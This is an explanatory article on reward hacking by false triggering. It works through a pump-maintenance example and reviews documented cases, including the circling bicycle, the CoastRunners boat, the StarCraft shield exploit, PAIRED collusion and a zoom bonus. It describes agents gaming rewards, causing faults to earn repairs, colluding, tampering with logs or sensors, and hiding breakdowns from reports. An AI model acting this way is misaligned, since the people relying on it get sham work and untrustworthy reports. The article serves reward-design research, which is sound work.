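# Reward hacking by triggering rewarded actions without need, and how to design rewards against it

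## What it means to trigger a rewarded action without need

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards whatever brought higher numbers. Designers often tie this number, called the reward, to an action that usually helps, such as calling a repair crew. The program can then raise its score by calling the crew when nothing is wrong, or by causing a fault and calling the crew to fix it. Both are cases of false triggering, which means taking or provoking a rewarded action without real need, where need is a condition that makes the action worth taking. False triggering is a form of reward hacking, in which a program gets high reward in a way its designer did not intend and would not want.

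### Agents, rewards and a pump

The agent is the program that chooses actions, and its environment is everything it acts on. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, describes their interaction as a loop. At each step, the agent observes the current state (the environment's condition) and selects an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from the whole history of actions and observations to probabilities for the next action. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to increase total reward.

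Suppose an agent monitors a plant's only pump through sensors. At every step, it can either call a repair crew or do nothing. The state is the pump's actual condition, sound or faulty. A simple policy would be to call whenever vibration has stayed high for an hour. The designer sets the reward, which we assume for now is a fixed amount for every call. The agent never observes the pump's condition directly, only readings that depend on it, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls partial observability. From these readings, the agent can at best estimate the probability of a fault.

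Rewards arrive at different times, so the designer also needs a rule for adding them up. The discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1, supplies one by shrinking later rewards:

total = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ^2 r_2 + ...

When the discount factor γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and when it is 1, all future rewards count equally. At 0.9, one of the values Murphy works through, a reward ten steps away keeps about a third of its value (0.9^10 is roughly 0.35). A needless call is rewarded at once, so it is attractive at any discount factor. Damaging the pump to earn a repair reward later is worthwhile only if later rewards count, so an agent with γ = 0 gains nothing by it. That is a poor reason to choose zero, because the agent would also disregard a breakdown next month.

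### Why designers pay for actions

The plant's owner wants a pump that runs, but a designer might reward the repair call instead, mostly because of timing. The only result of a good decision today may be that a breakdown doesn't happen months from now, which leaves no record. Murphy describes the general problem as sparse reward, where the reward is zero for almost every state and action, so the agent rarely gets feedback. Even when a result arrives, the training process has to work out which of many earlier actions produced it, a difficulty that Leike and colleagues discuss as credit assignment. A repair call avoids both problems because it happens at a known time and leaves a work order.

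*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of accounts of machine learning systems that surprised their makers, gives a clear example from the dungeon game NetHack. A player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. Wins are easy to detect, but they are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning gets nothing usable to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train on the game's score, which rises when the agent kills monsters, collects gold or descends. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

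Reward shaping adds reward for intermediate steps so that an agent learns faster, but it can change which policy is best. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that earns a small extra reward for touching the ball. The agent might learn to touch the ball, let go and touch it again, without ever winning.

A second reason for using substitutes, according to Dharna and colleagues, is that some aims, such as an appropriately polite tone of voice, are too hard to state precisely. The pump's owner, by contrast, could easily write down running costs and downtime, but would have to wait for them. The substitute is therefore a convenience, and a designer can at least check it later against the actual costs and downtime.

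Not every reward for an action is dangerous. Dharna and colleagues point out that a reward function can't be judged apart from the environment in which the agent will earn the reward. Rewarding an agent for collecting items along a path is a sensible way to get it to follow the path if each item appears once, but if the items reappear, the agent can stand still and collect them forever. Repair calls are like items that reappear, because the agent can make another call at the next step unless something limits them.

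### The cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard illustration of false triggering, a fictional office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for cleaning up messes, it "may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward". It could repeatedly tip over a wastebasket and sweep up the contents. Because the robot cleans up a real mess each time, it earns the reward under the rule as written.

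The word "intentionally" is stronger than the argument requires. Training makes an action more probable when high reward follows it, so if tipping and sweeping earns more reward than sweeping alone, the policy can drift that way without any plan to cheat. Nothing in training marks the trick as illegitimate, and Amodei and colleagues observe that, to the agent, an exploit is just part of how the environment works. They also expect an agent that has found an easy source of reward to stay with it. A designer who spots the behaviour halfway through training therefore can't count on more training to remove it.

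A second version of the robot is closer to the per-call reward at the pump. The designer notices that the amount of cleaning done normally tracks the amount of bleach used, and rewards bleach use. The robot may then pour bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues give this as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Similarly, the number of repair calls is a fair guide to how many faults an agent has dealt with only if the designer doesn't reward calls.

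*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) reports a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, who compare the reward the designer gives (the proxy) with the reward the designer cares about (the true reward). The proxy is unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. A reward for each call fails this test, because replacing a policy that calls on bad readings with one that calls at every step raises both the proxy and the plant's costs. Skalse and colleagues proved that if every possible randomised policy counts, no proxy is unhackable unless one of the two rewards is constant. A designer therefore can't expect to find a reward that is unhackable in this sense, and has to ask instead how much reward a particular hack would gain.

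### False reports and created need

At the pump, false triggering takes two forms. In a false report, the agent signals a need that does not exist. It calls the crew to a sound pump, and it gets the reward even though the crew opens the casing and finds nothing wrong. In created need, the agent causes a fault, or lets one develop, and then earns reward for dealing with it. An agent that also controls the pump's speed could run the pump hard until a bearing wears out. An agent that can only watch the pump and call the crew could leave the first signs of wear unreported, when a small adjustment would be enough, and call once the bearing has failed. It has a reason to wait if the reward is larger for a serious repair than for a minor one.

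A competent mechanic who inspects the pump when the call comes in will expose a false report, but the same inspection won't expose created need, because the fault is real and the crew's work is necessary. To catch created need, someone has to ask what condition the pump would have been in had the agent acted otherwise. If a designer responds to false reports by rewarding only faults that the crew confirms, the agent gains nothing from a false report but can still gain as much as before by breaking the pump. An agent able to break it now has no easier way to get more reward. This also costs the plant more than false reports did, since it pays for the fault as well as the visit.

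Creating a need is harder for the agent than falsely reporting one. The agent must have some influence over the pump, or at least be free to delay, and it must complete a sequence of steps before it gets the reward. A false report takes one action and is rewarded immediately, so the agent will probably discover it sooner in training. But agents can learn the longer sequence too. Dharna and colleagues report that agents rewarded for damage in the game StarCraft II let their opponents' shields recover so they could damage them again.

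### Honest errors

Some needless calls are honest errors. Sensors are noisy, and a passing truck can shake a pump in much the same way as a failing bearing. An agent that calls because of such a reading may have had good reason to, if a fault was probable enough to justify the visit, even though the pump turned out to be fine. A plant that wants to catch most of its faults has to accept some of these errors. The cleaning robot can make them too, because its camera gives it a partial and imperfect view of the office.

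In the log, a false report can look exactly like an honest error. Honest errors come from calls that depend on how probable a fault is and what a visit and a breakdown would cost the plant, while false reports depend on what the agent earns. One way to tell them apart, at least in simulation, is to keep the sensors as they are, retrain the agent with a smaller payment per call, and see whether the calls on weak evidence drop off. If they do, the payment was producing them. Buying a better sensor also separates the two, since it reduces honest errors but not false reports. The agent still earns just as much for a call on a pump that is certainly sound.

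In practice there is no sharp line between the two. For any set of payments and costs there is an alarm threshold, the probability of a fault above which raising an alarm is worthwhile. A generous payment pushes the agent's threshold below that of the plant's owner. When the probability of a fault lies between the two thresholds, the agent raises an alarm based on real evidence, but less of it than the owner would accept. An agent can therefore trigger false alarms often without ever raising one on a pump that looks perfectly healthy.

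### Tampering with the reward

An agent might also obtain the reward directly, without using the repair crew. Leike and colleagues divide reward hacking into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Their possible targets for tampering include the observation used to compute the reward, the code that computes it and the machine register that holds the result. Amodei and colleagues, who call tampering by its older name, "wireheading", give the example of a board-game agent that alters the sensor counting its score. At the pump, an agent with write access to the maintenance log could record repairs that never took place.

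False triggering is gaming rather than tampering, because the agent really does make the call, the log records it correctly, and the reward code works as its author wrote it. Leike and colleagues suggest that tampering may call for stronger software and hardware around the reward, while gaming calls for a more accurate reward. A log that no agent can edit is useful, but it won't stop an agent from calling a crew every morning when none is needed.

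The labels vary between authors. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* uses "specification gaming" both as another name for reward hacking in general and as one of six categories within it, with tampering as a separate category. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, sorts hacks by where they happen, and groups reward tampering with rewritten tests and exploited logs as attacks on the environment. Some hacks also fit more than one category. If the designer rewards only calls that a temperature sensor supports, and the agent finds a way to warm the sensor, the result is a false report. It is also tampering by the list in Leike and colleagues, because the agent has corrupted the observation behind the reward. The designer would need defences against both.

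### Silence

The opposite failure is not acting or reporting when there is a need. If Amodei and colleagues' cleaning robot earns reward for not seeing any messes, it may close its eyes, cover messes with something it can't see through, or hide when people are around so that they can't tell it about new ones.

The obvious cures for false triggering produce silence. To stop needless visits, a designer might penalize the agent for every call. If the penalty is high enough, the best policy is never to call, so false reports drop to zero and the pump runs until it breaks. Silence can also be the first half of created need, if the agent lets a fault grow without reporting it and a rewarded repair follows.

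Judging a remedy therefore requires counting both the calls the agent makes when the pump is working and the faults it fails to report. The first count is zero for an agent that never calls, so a drop in it may mean that the agent has become better at recognising faults or only that it calls less often.

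## Calculating whether a reward makes false alarms pay

Before training an agent, a designer can calculate whether a reward would encourage false triggering by comparing what each behavior costs the plant with the reward the agent gets for it.

### The plant's alarm threshold

Suppose the pump has a 2% chance of developing a fault in each shift, regardless of any faults in earlier shifts. Calling the crew costs 1,000 whether or not there is a fault, and the crew repairs any fault there is. If there is a fault and nobody calls the crew, the plant loses 20,000, which covers the breakdown and getting the pump ready for the next shift.

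Let p be the probability of a fault, given the sensor readings in a particular shift. Calling costs 1,000 for certain. Not calling costs 20,000 with probability p, or 20,000p on average. The two are equal when

p = 1,000 / 20,000 = 5%

The plant's alarm threshold is a 5% probability of a fault, where the average loss avoided equals the 1,000 cost of a call. At 3%, the average loss is 600, so the plant should not call the crew. At 10%, the average loss is 2,000, so the call is worth making even though the crew will find a sound pump nine times out of ten.

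Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general formula for choices of this kind and warns against measuring costs from different baselines. For example, a designer might enter a cost of zero for a call that finds a fault because the call was correct, even though the crew still charges 1,000 for it. This mistake lowers the threshold from 5% to 1,000/21,000, or 4.8%, which hardly matters. If a missed fault cost only 2,000, though, the same mistake would lower the threshold from 50% to 33%. Elkan found this kind of mistake in a published set of German credit data, where refusing a loan costs 1 if the customer would have repaid and 0 otherwise, although the bank keeps its money either way.

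### Costs over 100 shifts

We can use the threshold to decide what to do in a single shift. To compare whole policies, we can add up their average costs over 100 shifts, 2 of which have a fault. The last column of the table shows what an agent would earn if its only reward were 500 per call.

| Policy | Calls | Missed faults | Cost to the plant | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never call (no agent) | 0 | 2 | 40,000 | 0 |
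| Call every shift | 100 | 0 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Perfect detector | 2 | 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Detector with 90% hits and 5% false alarms | 6.7 | 0.2 | 10,700 | 3,350 |

The detector in the last row catches 90% of the 2 faults, which makes 1.8 calls, and raises a false alarm in 5% of the 98 sound shifts, which makes another 4.9. Those calls cost 6,700, and the 0.2 missed faults cost 4,000. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives the same sum as a formula for weather warnings:

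cost = nsL − ns(L − C)H + n(1 − s)CF

Here n is the number of shifts, s the fault rate, L the loss from a missed fault and C the cost of a call. H is the share of faults that the detector catches, and F is the share of shifts without a fault in which it raises an alarm. The first term is the cost of never calling, the second is the amount saved by catching faults, and the third is the amount spent on false alarms. For the pump, the total is 40,000 − 34,200 + 4,900 = 10,700.

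The 2% fault rate is below the 5% threshold, so never calling the crew is cheaper than calling it every shift. A plant with no sensors should never call the crew. Using the detector is much better than never calling, and with the same hit rate it would still be worth using until its false-alarm rate reached about 35%.

Of this detector's 6.7 calls, 4.9 are still for a pump with no fault, so an alarm means only a 27% chance of a fault. That is well above 5%, so the plant is right to respond. A manager who looked only at the share of wasted visits, 73%, might switch off a detector that saves the plant 29,300 every 100 shifts.

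An owner may also care about how bad an unlucky run can be, which averages don't show. With no agent, there is about a 5% chance of five or more faults in 100 shifts, which would cost at least as much as calling every time. Stephenson shows that someone who wants to limit the largest losses should accept more false alarms than someone who wants the lowest average loss. In his worked example, the best false-alarm rate rises from 8% to 23%. An owner who can't afford a bad month may therefore want a threshold below 5%, and the designer should find that out before judging that an agent calls too often.

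### Paying 500 per call

If the agent's only reward is 500 per call, calling every shift earns it 50,000, fifty times as much as perfect detection. Calling every shift also costs the plant more than any other policy. The reward depends only on the number of calls, so the agent can maximise it without using the sensors. This doesn't simply reverse the plant's ranking of policies, because never calling is a poor policy for the plant and also earns the agent nothing.

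The 500 is a training reward, not money, so it isn't one of the plant's costs. If the plant paid it to a contractor in cash, constant calling would cost 150,000.

### The agent's own threshold

A designer can add charges to the reward as well as bonuses. Let b be the bonus for each call, k the amount the reward deducts for each call, and m the amount it deducts for each missed fault. A call then earns the agent b − k for certain, and not calling earns −pm on average. The agent does better by calling when b − k is greater than −pm, which means when

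p > (k − b) / m

The right-hand side is the agent's alarm threshold. The table gives this threshold for several rewards, starting with one whose penalties equal the plant's costs.

| Bonus b | Charge per call k | Charge per missed fault m | Agent's threshold | Best policy for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 5% | Call when the plant would want it |
| 500 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 2.5% | Call on weaker evidence |
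| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 0% | Always call |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0 | None | Never call |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | None | Always call |

With a bonus of 1,000, the agent loses nothing by calling, so any chance of a fault justifies a call. With a larger bonus, the agent would gain by calling even when the pump is certainly sound.

When m is zero, the formula divides by zero, so we have to use the comparison it came from. In the fourth row, the agent loses 500 for each call and nothing for a missed fault, so it never calls, and the plant again pays 40,000 per 100 shifts.

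The harm from a lowered threshold depends on the sensors. With the 90% detector, the probability of a fault is 27% after an alarm and 0.2% when the detector is quiet. Thresholds of 2.5% and 5% both lie between these values, so the 500 bonus doesn't change when the agent should call to maximize its reward. The agent would gain by calling on quiet shifts only if the bonus exceeded about 957.

A cruder sensor might react to every fault but also to half of all sound shifts. It would give 51 alarms per 100 shifts, of which 2 are real, so each alarm has a 3.9% chance of indicating a fault. The owner should ignore this sensor, because answering every alarm costs 51,000 and never calling costs 40,000. The agent with the 500 bonus should answer every alarm, because each call costs it only 500, and the total of 25,500 is less than the 40,000 it would lose by never calling. The bonus therefore costs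 the plant 11,000 with this sensor, though it did no harm with the better detector.

A reward can include a bonus and still set the right threshold, because the threshold depends only on the ratio (k − b)/m. If the designer keeps the 500 bonus but charges 10,000 for a missed fault instead of 20,000, the threshold returns to 5%. The net charge for a call and the charge for a missed fault are then both half of what the plant pays, and Elkan points out that multiplying every cost by the same positive number doesn't change any decision.

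For the same reason, a designer can cause false alarms without adding a bonus. Doubling the penalty for a missed fault to 40,000 lowers the threshold to 2.5%, as the 500 bonus did. A designer can do this by accident if the reward deducts 20,000 for each breakdown and also adds 20,000 for each breakdown the agent prevents. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) includes this kind of double counting in a list of eight sanity checks for reward functions.

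The timing of the charges matters too. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) treats the reward and the discount factor as a pair because together they determine how behaviours rank. Suppose the reward contains no bonus and uses the plant's true costs, but the charge for a missed fault arrives 20 shifts late. With a discount factor of 0.9, the 20,000 charge counts for only about 2,430 when the agent decides, so its threshold for calling rises to 41%. An alarm from the 90% detector means only a 27% chance of a fault, so the agent no longer calls even then, although every price in the reward is correct.

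### The exposure check

The same arithmetic gives a procedure for checking any reward that includes payment for actions:

1. List every event that changes the agent's reward, including the charges.
2. For each payment, ask whether the agent can cause the event, or claim that it happened, without any need. For each charge, ask whether the agent can avoid it or keep it off the record.
3. Work out what the agent earns from one needless repetition, after all charges.
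4. Look for loops, which are sequences of actions that return the environment to where it started, and add up the reward around each one.

At the pump, the agent can trigger the event "crew called" whenever it likes. Whether it can avoid the penalty for a missed fault depends on how breakdowns are recorded. If the plant's flow meter records them, the agent has little influence over the penalty, but if the record is the agent's own shift report, it can avoid the penalty by leaving the breakdown out.

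A needless call earns 500 if the reward is only a payment of 500 per call. If the reward also deducts the crew's cost of 1,000, the same call loses 500. The calculation should also subtract any fine for an unconfirmed call, multiplied by the chance that an inspection leads to the fine.

A needless call is the shortest possible loop, because the pump has no fault before or after it. In a longer loop, the agent might cause a fault and then report it, so the total reward has to include every step. If the total is positive, the agent can keep gaining reward by repeating the loop as often as time allows.

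The total should count only what the agent gains compared with behaving properly over the same period. If the agent earns a flat 300 per shift for being on duty, it gets the 300 with or without a needless call, so that money is no reason to make one. When a trained agent has already done something suspicious, Knox and colleagues suggest taking the record of what it did, changing as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour, and calculating the reward for both versions. If the original earns more, the reward probably has a loophole.

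The designer also needs to calculate the agent's threshold and compare it with the owner's, because a reward with no profitable loops can still produce needless calls. With a bonus of 500 and the true costs charged, a call to a pump that is certainly sound loses the agent 500, so the reward passes step 4. But the agent's threshold is still 2.5%, and with the crude sensor the reward still produces 49 needless calls per 100 shifts.

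Knox and colleagues examined published rewards for training self-driving cars and found nine with enough detail for this kind of calculation. Seven of the nine gave a higher total to a drive that ends in a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked.

They then calculated how often a car could crash before driving became no better than staying parked, the counterpart of the agent's alarm threshold. Even the strictest of the nine rewards favoured driving at a crash rate about 2,000 times their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine came from a racing video game, so real-world safety standards apply only to the others. All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had trained an agent, looked at the results and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. That process can leave a badly set crash penalty unnoticed, because the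 designers may stop adjusting once the agent drives well enough in the conditions they happen to test.

### Why no such check is complete

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, base their formal definition on the same kind of comparison. Let J_1 be a policy's expected total under the true reward, which for the pump is the plant's costs with a minus sign, and J_2 its expected total under the reward the agent receives. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π' for which

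J_1(π) < J_1(π') and J_2(π) > J_2(π')

At 500 per call, constant calling and perfect detection are such a pair.

Whether a reward counts as unhackable depends on which policies are compared. Under the reward with a 500 bonus and the true costs charged, the agent loses 1,000 with perfect detection, 7,350 with the 90% detector, 40,000 if it never calls and 50,000 if it always does. The plant ranks these four policies from the first table in the same order, so the reward is unhackable relative to them. Adding a fifth policy, answering every alarm from the crude sensor, makes the reward hackable, because the agent does better under this policy than if it never calls, but the plant does worse.

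When the set contains every policy, including those that act partly at random, the only unhackable pairs of rewards are those in which one reward is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. For example, the plant's true costs and a reward that charges the agent exactly half of each cost rank all policies the same way. The abstract of Skalse and colleagues mentions only the constant reward, but their theorem includes both cases.

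The pump example shows why the result holds. Under the reward with the 500 bonus, each extra percentage point of false alarms costs the plant 980 per 100 shifts and lowers the agent's reward by 490. Each extra point of hits saves the plant 380 and raises the agent's reward by 390. The plant therefore needs about 2.6 extra points of hits to offset each point of false alarms, while the agent needs only about 1.3. A change that adds two points of hits and one of false alarms falls between these rates, so it raises the agent's reward by 290 but costs the plant 220.

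A change like this is possible whenever the two rates differ, and an agent that can randomise can make the change as small as necessary. The general proof replaces hits and false alarms with visit counts. A visit count is how often a policy takes a particular action in a particular state, with later visits discounted. A policy's expected total is a weighted sum of its visit counts, just as the plant's cost is a weighted sum of hits and false alarms.

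Skalse and colleagues show that the result also holds if we consider only policies that come close to the highest possible reward, or only policies that are almost free of randomness. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a more general proof. Both papers assume a finite number of states and actions and an agent that can see the true state. The pump agent sees only sensor readings, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it, but the example above needs only a choice of hit and false-alarm rates.

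Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list of policies, there is an unhackable reward that is neither constant nor identical in ranking to the true one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. A designer who lets the agent choose among only five fixed alarm settings can check a reward by comparing all ten pairs of settings, but the agent will be less flexible.

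Leaving something out of a reward can also be safe when the list is finite. Skalse and colleagues describe a household robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot earns 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the reward never ranks two combinations in the opposite order from the owner. If it earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two. Roughly, an omission is safe when everything left out matters less in total than any single thing the reward still includes.

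A hackable reward doesn't always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, since it counts every reversed pair of policies, even if the difference is tiny or training is unlikely to reach them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if it is correlated with the true reward under a reference policy, but the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

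For the pump, the reference could be having no agent, which costs the plant 40,000. With the 90% detector, the reward with the 500 bonus passes this test because the agent's best policy costs the plant 10,700. With the crude sensor, the same reward fails because that cost rises to 51,000. This test is the more useful one for most designers because it shows whether the plant would be worse off with the agent than without it.

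The answer still depends on estimates. If the true fault rate were 6% instead of 2%, never calling would cost 120,000 per 100 shifts and constant calling would still cost 100,000, so the plant's ranking of the two would reverse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar result for simulators. If a simulator models the environment's behavior incorrectly and the set of policies is rich enough, it will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, unless it ranks all of them correctly or gives them all the same value.

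The check also covers only the events and tricks that someone thought to list. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which AI agents attacked 1,968 command-line tasks and found 323 of them hackable, about one in six. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training two language models, describes a similar search before training. The developers removed the weaknesses they found but kept auditing the models' behaviour throughout training, because a model that is still learning may discover shortcuts that the search missed.

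## What trained agents have done when an action was rewarded

Since at least the 1990s, agents have found loops of actions that earned reward repeatedly, usually to the surprise of the people training them. The pump is a constructed example. The agents in the documented cases rode a simulated bicycle, played video games, answered questions about pictures, chatted with the public or reviewed code. Most of them, like the pump agent, could earn reward by doing something that nobody needed done.

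### Riding in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. An untrained agent that keeps falling over will almost never reach the goal by chance, so they also rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal, without penalising it for moving away. The agent learned to ride in circles near the starting point.

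Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each metre of approach, and the goal is 1,000 metres away. A circle 60 metres across takes the bicycle about 60 metres closer and then 60 metres back, so each lap earns 60. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 once, and the circling agent overtakes that total on its 17th lap. If the reward also deducts 1 for each metre of retreat, a lap earns nothing. (Potential-based shaping, which pays only for changes in a fixed score of the state, generalises this repair.)

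The bicycle has the structure of created need, because the agent gives up ground and then earns reward for recovering it.

A boat-racing agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 could earn points repeatedly without having to undo anything. People who play the game, CoastRunners, try to finish ahead of the other boats, but the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. According to OpenAI's account, which Dharna and colleagues reproduce, researchers normally used a game's own score as the reward, and OpenAI assumed that this score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but scored on average 20% higher than human players.

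The agent only repeats a rewarded action. The targets reappear on their own, and the agent neither makes false reports nor causes damage that it later repairs. A designer who looked only at its 20% higher score would have concluded that it raced better than people do.

Dharna and colleagues suggest that the agent would probably not have learned to circle on a track with no lagoon or with the targets laid out differently. But changing the track would not change the reward, and another track might also have a lagoon. A reward that counted each target only once per race would prevent this particular exploit on any track, though it would require recording which targets the agent had already hit.

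### Waiting for the damage to grow back

The behavior of StarCraft II agents that let enemy shields recover before attacking again is closer to a maintenance problem. They played in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit of an army. To give frequent feedback, its designers rewarded damage to the enemy, measured as lost hit points or shield points. The shields of one race, the Protoss, regenerate, while most other damage is permanent.

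If an enemy has 100 hit points and 50 shield points, and each point of damage earns 1, killing it at once earns 150. If the agents instead strip the shield and back off until it regrows, they earn another 50 each time they strip it again, and they can still collect the 100 hit points at the end. They can keep adding reward this way as long as the battle lasts and they survive. Dharna and colleagues quote one of the designers, Mikayel Samvelyan, who says the agents did this even when they could have finished the enemy off.

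The agents create the need by delay, leaving the enemy alone until the game restores its shield. The pump agent does the same when it ignores early wear until the bearing fails, and an investigator would find it hard to blame the failure on any single action in the log. Further training can find new loops after one is patched. When the challenge's designers patched this exploit, the agents found a way to break the simulator itself.

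Dharna and colleagues also describe an agent that seems to have produced the weakness it was rewarded for exposing. In PAIRED, a method Dennis and colleagues published in 2020, one agent designs practice tasks for two others, a stronger player (the antagonist) and a learner (the protagonist). The designer's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. A large gap is supposed to mean that a task is possible but the learner hasn't mastered it yet, which makes it good practice.

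Dennis and colleagues tried this on a robotics problem in which the designing agent could apply forces to the players' joints as they moved. The designing agent appeared to distinguish between the two players and push the learner noticeably harder. This raised the gap, and so the reward, but the gap no longer indicated what the learner needed to practise. Training in this setting failed. The antagonist's reward was the same gap, so it had no incentive to resist. Dharna and colleagues treat the case as collusion.

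A plant would create the same incentive if it rewarded an inspection agent for each weakness found in a pump and also let the agent decide how hard to run the pump during the inspection. The agent could find plenty of weaknesses by running the pump beyond its limits.

### A bonus for zooming in

None of these accounts includes a matching run without the reward for the action, so they can't show how much of the behaviour that reward caused. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) made that comparison in *Diversity Over Frequency* for a tool bonus, an extra reward developers add to encourage an agent to use a tool.

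Their agent, Mini-o3, is a language model that also takes images. It answers questions about photographs and can first zoom in by choosing a rectangle of the picture to enlarge, which it had learned to do in earlier training. Kim and colleagues trained it further on about 1,200 questions about three-dimensional layout, such as which way a person is facing, and tested it on 3DSRBench, a set of 5,250 multiple-choice questions of the same sort. They chose this test because zooming in helps with only some of the questions, so a good agent has to zoom selectively.

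The ordinary reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward with the bonus, which they took from an earlier system called DeepEyes, was

reward = correct + λ × correct × zoomed

Here "correct" is 1 if the answer is correct, "zoomed" is 1 if the agent zoomed at least once, and each is 0 otherwise. λ is the size of the bonus. Zooming before a wrong answer therefore earned nothing. A run is one attempt at one question, and in both versions about 20% of the agent's runs initially included a zoom.

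The table gives the results, including a second test called CV-Bench-3D, which asks about depth and distance.

| Training | Runs with a zoom at the end | Accuracy on 3DSRBench | Accuracy on CV-Bench-3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original Mini-o3 | about 20% | 54.5% | 77.6% |
| Correct answers only | about 2% | 59.2% | 76.7% |
| Correct answers plus zoom bonus | 100% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| Correct answers only, zoom banned | 0% | 58.1% | not given |
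| Correct answers plus pressure for variety | about 3% | 62.9% | 78.8% |

With the bonus, the agent ended up zooming in every run. It scored 0.7 percentage points higher on the main test than the run that rewarded only correct answers, or about 37 of the 5,250 questions, but 2.2 points lower on CV-Bench-3D. A 0.7-point difference could easily be luck in one training run, so the safest reading is that a fiftyfold increase in zooming helped little or not at all.

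Here too, the agent simply repeated the rewarded action. It performed each zoom and didn't misreport any. We can't tell from the totals which zooms were unnecessary, but if many of the extra ones had been useful, accuracy should have risen more than it did.

Kim and colleagues found that, partway through training, the agent with the bonus zoomed roughly three times as often per question as the agent without it. They also measured how much pairs of zooms on the same picture overlapped, dividing the shared area by the total area the two covered. The average was 0.557 with the bonus and 0.554 without, so the additional zooms mostly went back over the same parts of the picture. The agent's written reasoning before each zoom also became more repetitive as training went on. In one example, asked whether a man is facing a dressing room or a baby, the agent trained only on correct answers kept enlarging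 the man's upper body, although the pushchair mattered just as much.

Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repeated the comparison on questions about medical scans instead of spatial questions. They used OpenThinkIMG, an agent that can read text in images, detect and outline objects, mark points and draw axes. The bonus made the agent use tools almost always, and its accuracy was 47.2%, compared with 46.3% without the bonus.

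Kim and colleagues also tested the reward from a system called Pixel Reasoner. It rewards a zoom only while the agent zooms on that question less often than a target rate, and it deducts reward when a run exceeds a set number of zooms. In principle this is a more careful design, because the reward for zooming shrinks to zero as the agent approaches the target. They report the same trend, though, with more zooming but not much better answers.

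### Why requiring a correct answer didn't help

The condition in the bonus looks like a safeguard, because the agent can't earn anything by zooming and then answering badly. To see what it leaves open, let a be the chance of a correct answer without zooming and z the chance with it. Not zooming earns a on average, and zooming earns (1 + λ)z. Zooming therefore pays whenever

z > a / (1 + λ)

Suppose the agent gets 60% of questions right without zooming, and zooming adds a bonus worth half a correct answer (λ = 0.5), but only when the answer is correct. Zooming then earns more reward as long as the agent still gets more than 40% right. If zooming doesn't affect accuracy, the agent earns 0.9 per question with it and 0.6 without it. Requiring a correct answer therefore discourages zooming only when it makes the agent much less accurate.

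It also makes the bonus most reliable on the questions where the agent least needs a closer look. If the agent is sure of the answer before it zooms, it will collect the whole bonus. If the question is so hard that the agent will probably get it wrong with or without zooming, zooming earns almost nothing.

The training method used by Kim and colleagues strengthens this effect. For each question the agent produces a group of answers, and training compares each answer's reward with the others:

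training signal = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely. Suppose a group has eight answers, all correct, and two of them used the zoom. Without a bonus, all eight earn 1, and because their rewards are equal, the method rejects the group and draws new answers. With a bonus of 0.5 for zooming, the two answers that zoomed earn 1.5. Each of them then gets a signal of about +1.73, and each of the other six gets about −0.58.

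These signals are the same for a bonus of 0.01, because a smaller bonus shrinks the differences between the rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor. In a group where every answer is correct, even a tiny bonus pushes the agent towards zooming as strongly as a large one would, and the push ends only when all eight answers include a zoom. This fits the observed 100%, but it is a calculation from the formulas that the experiment did not test. In groups that mix right and wrong answers, correctness accounts for most of the spread in rewards, so a smaller bonus does have less effect.

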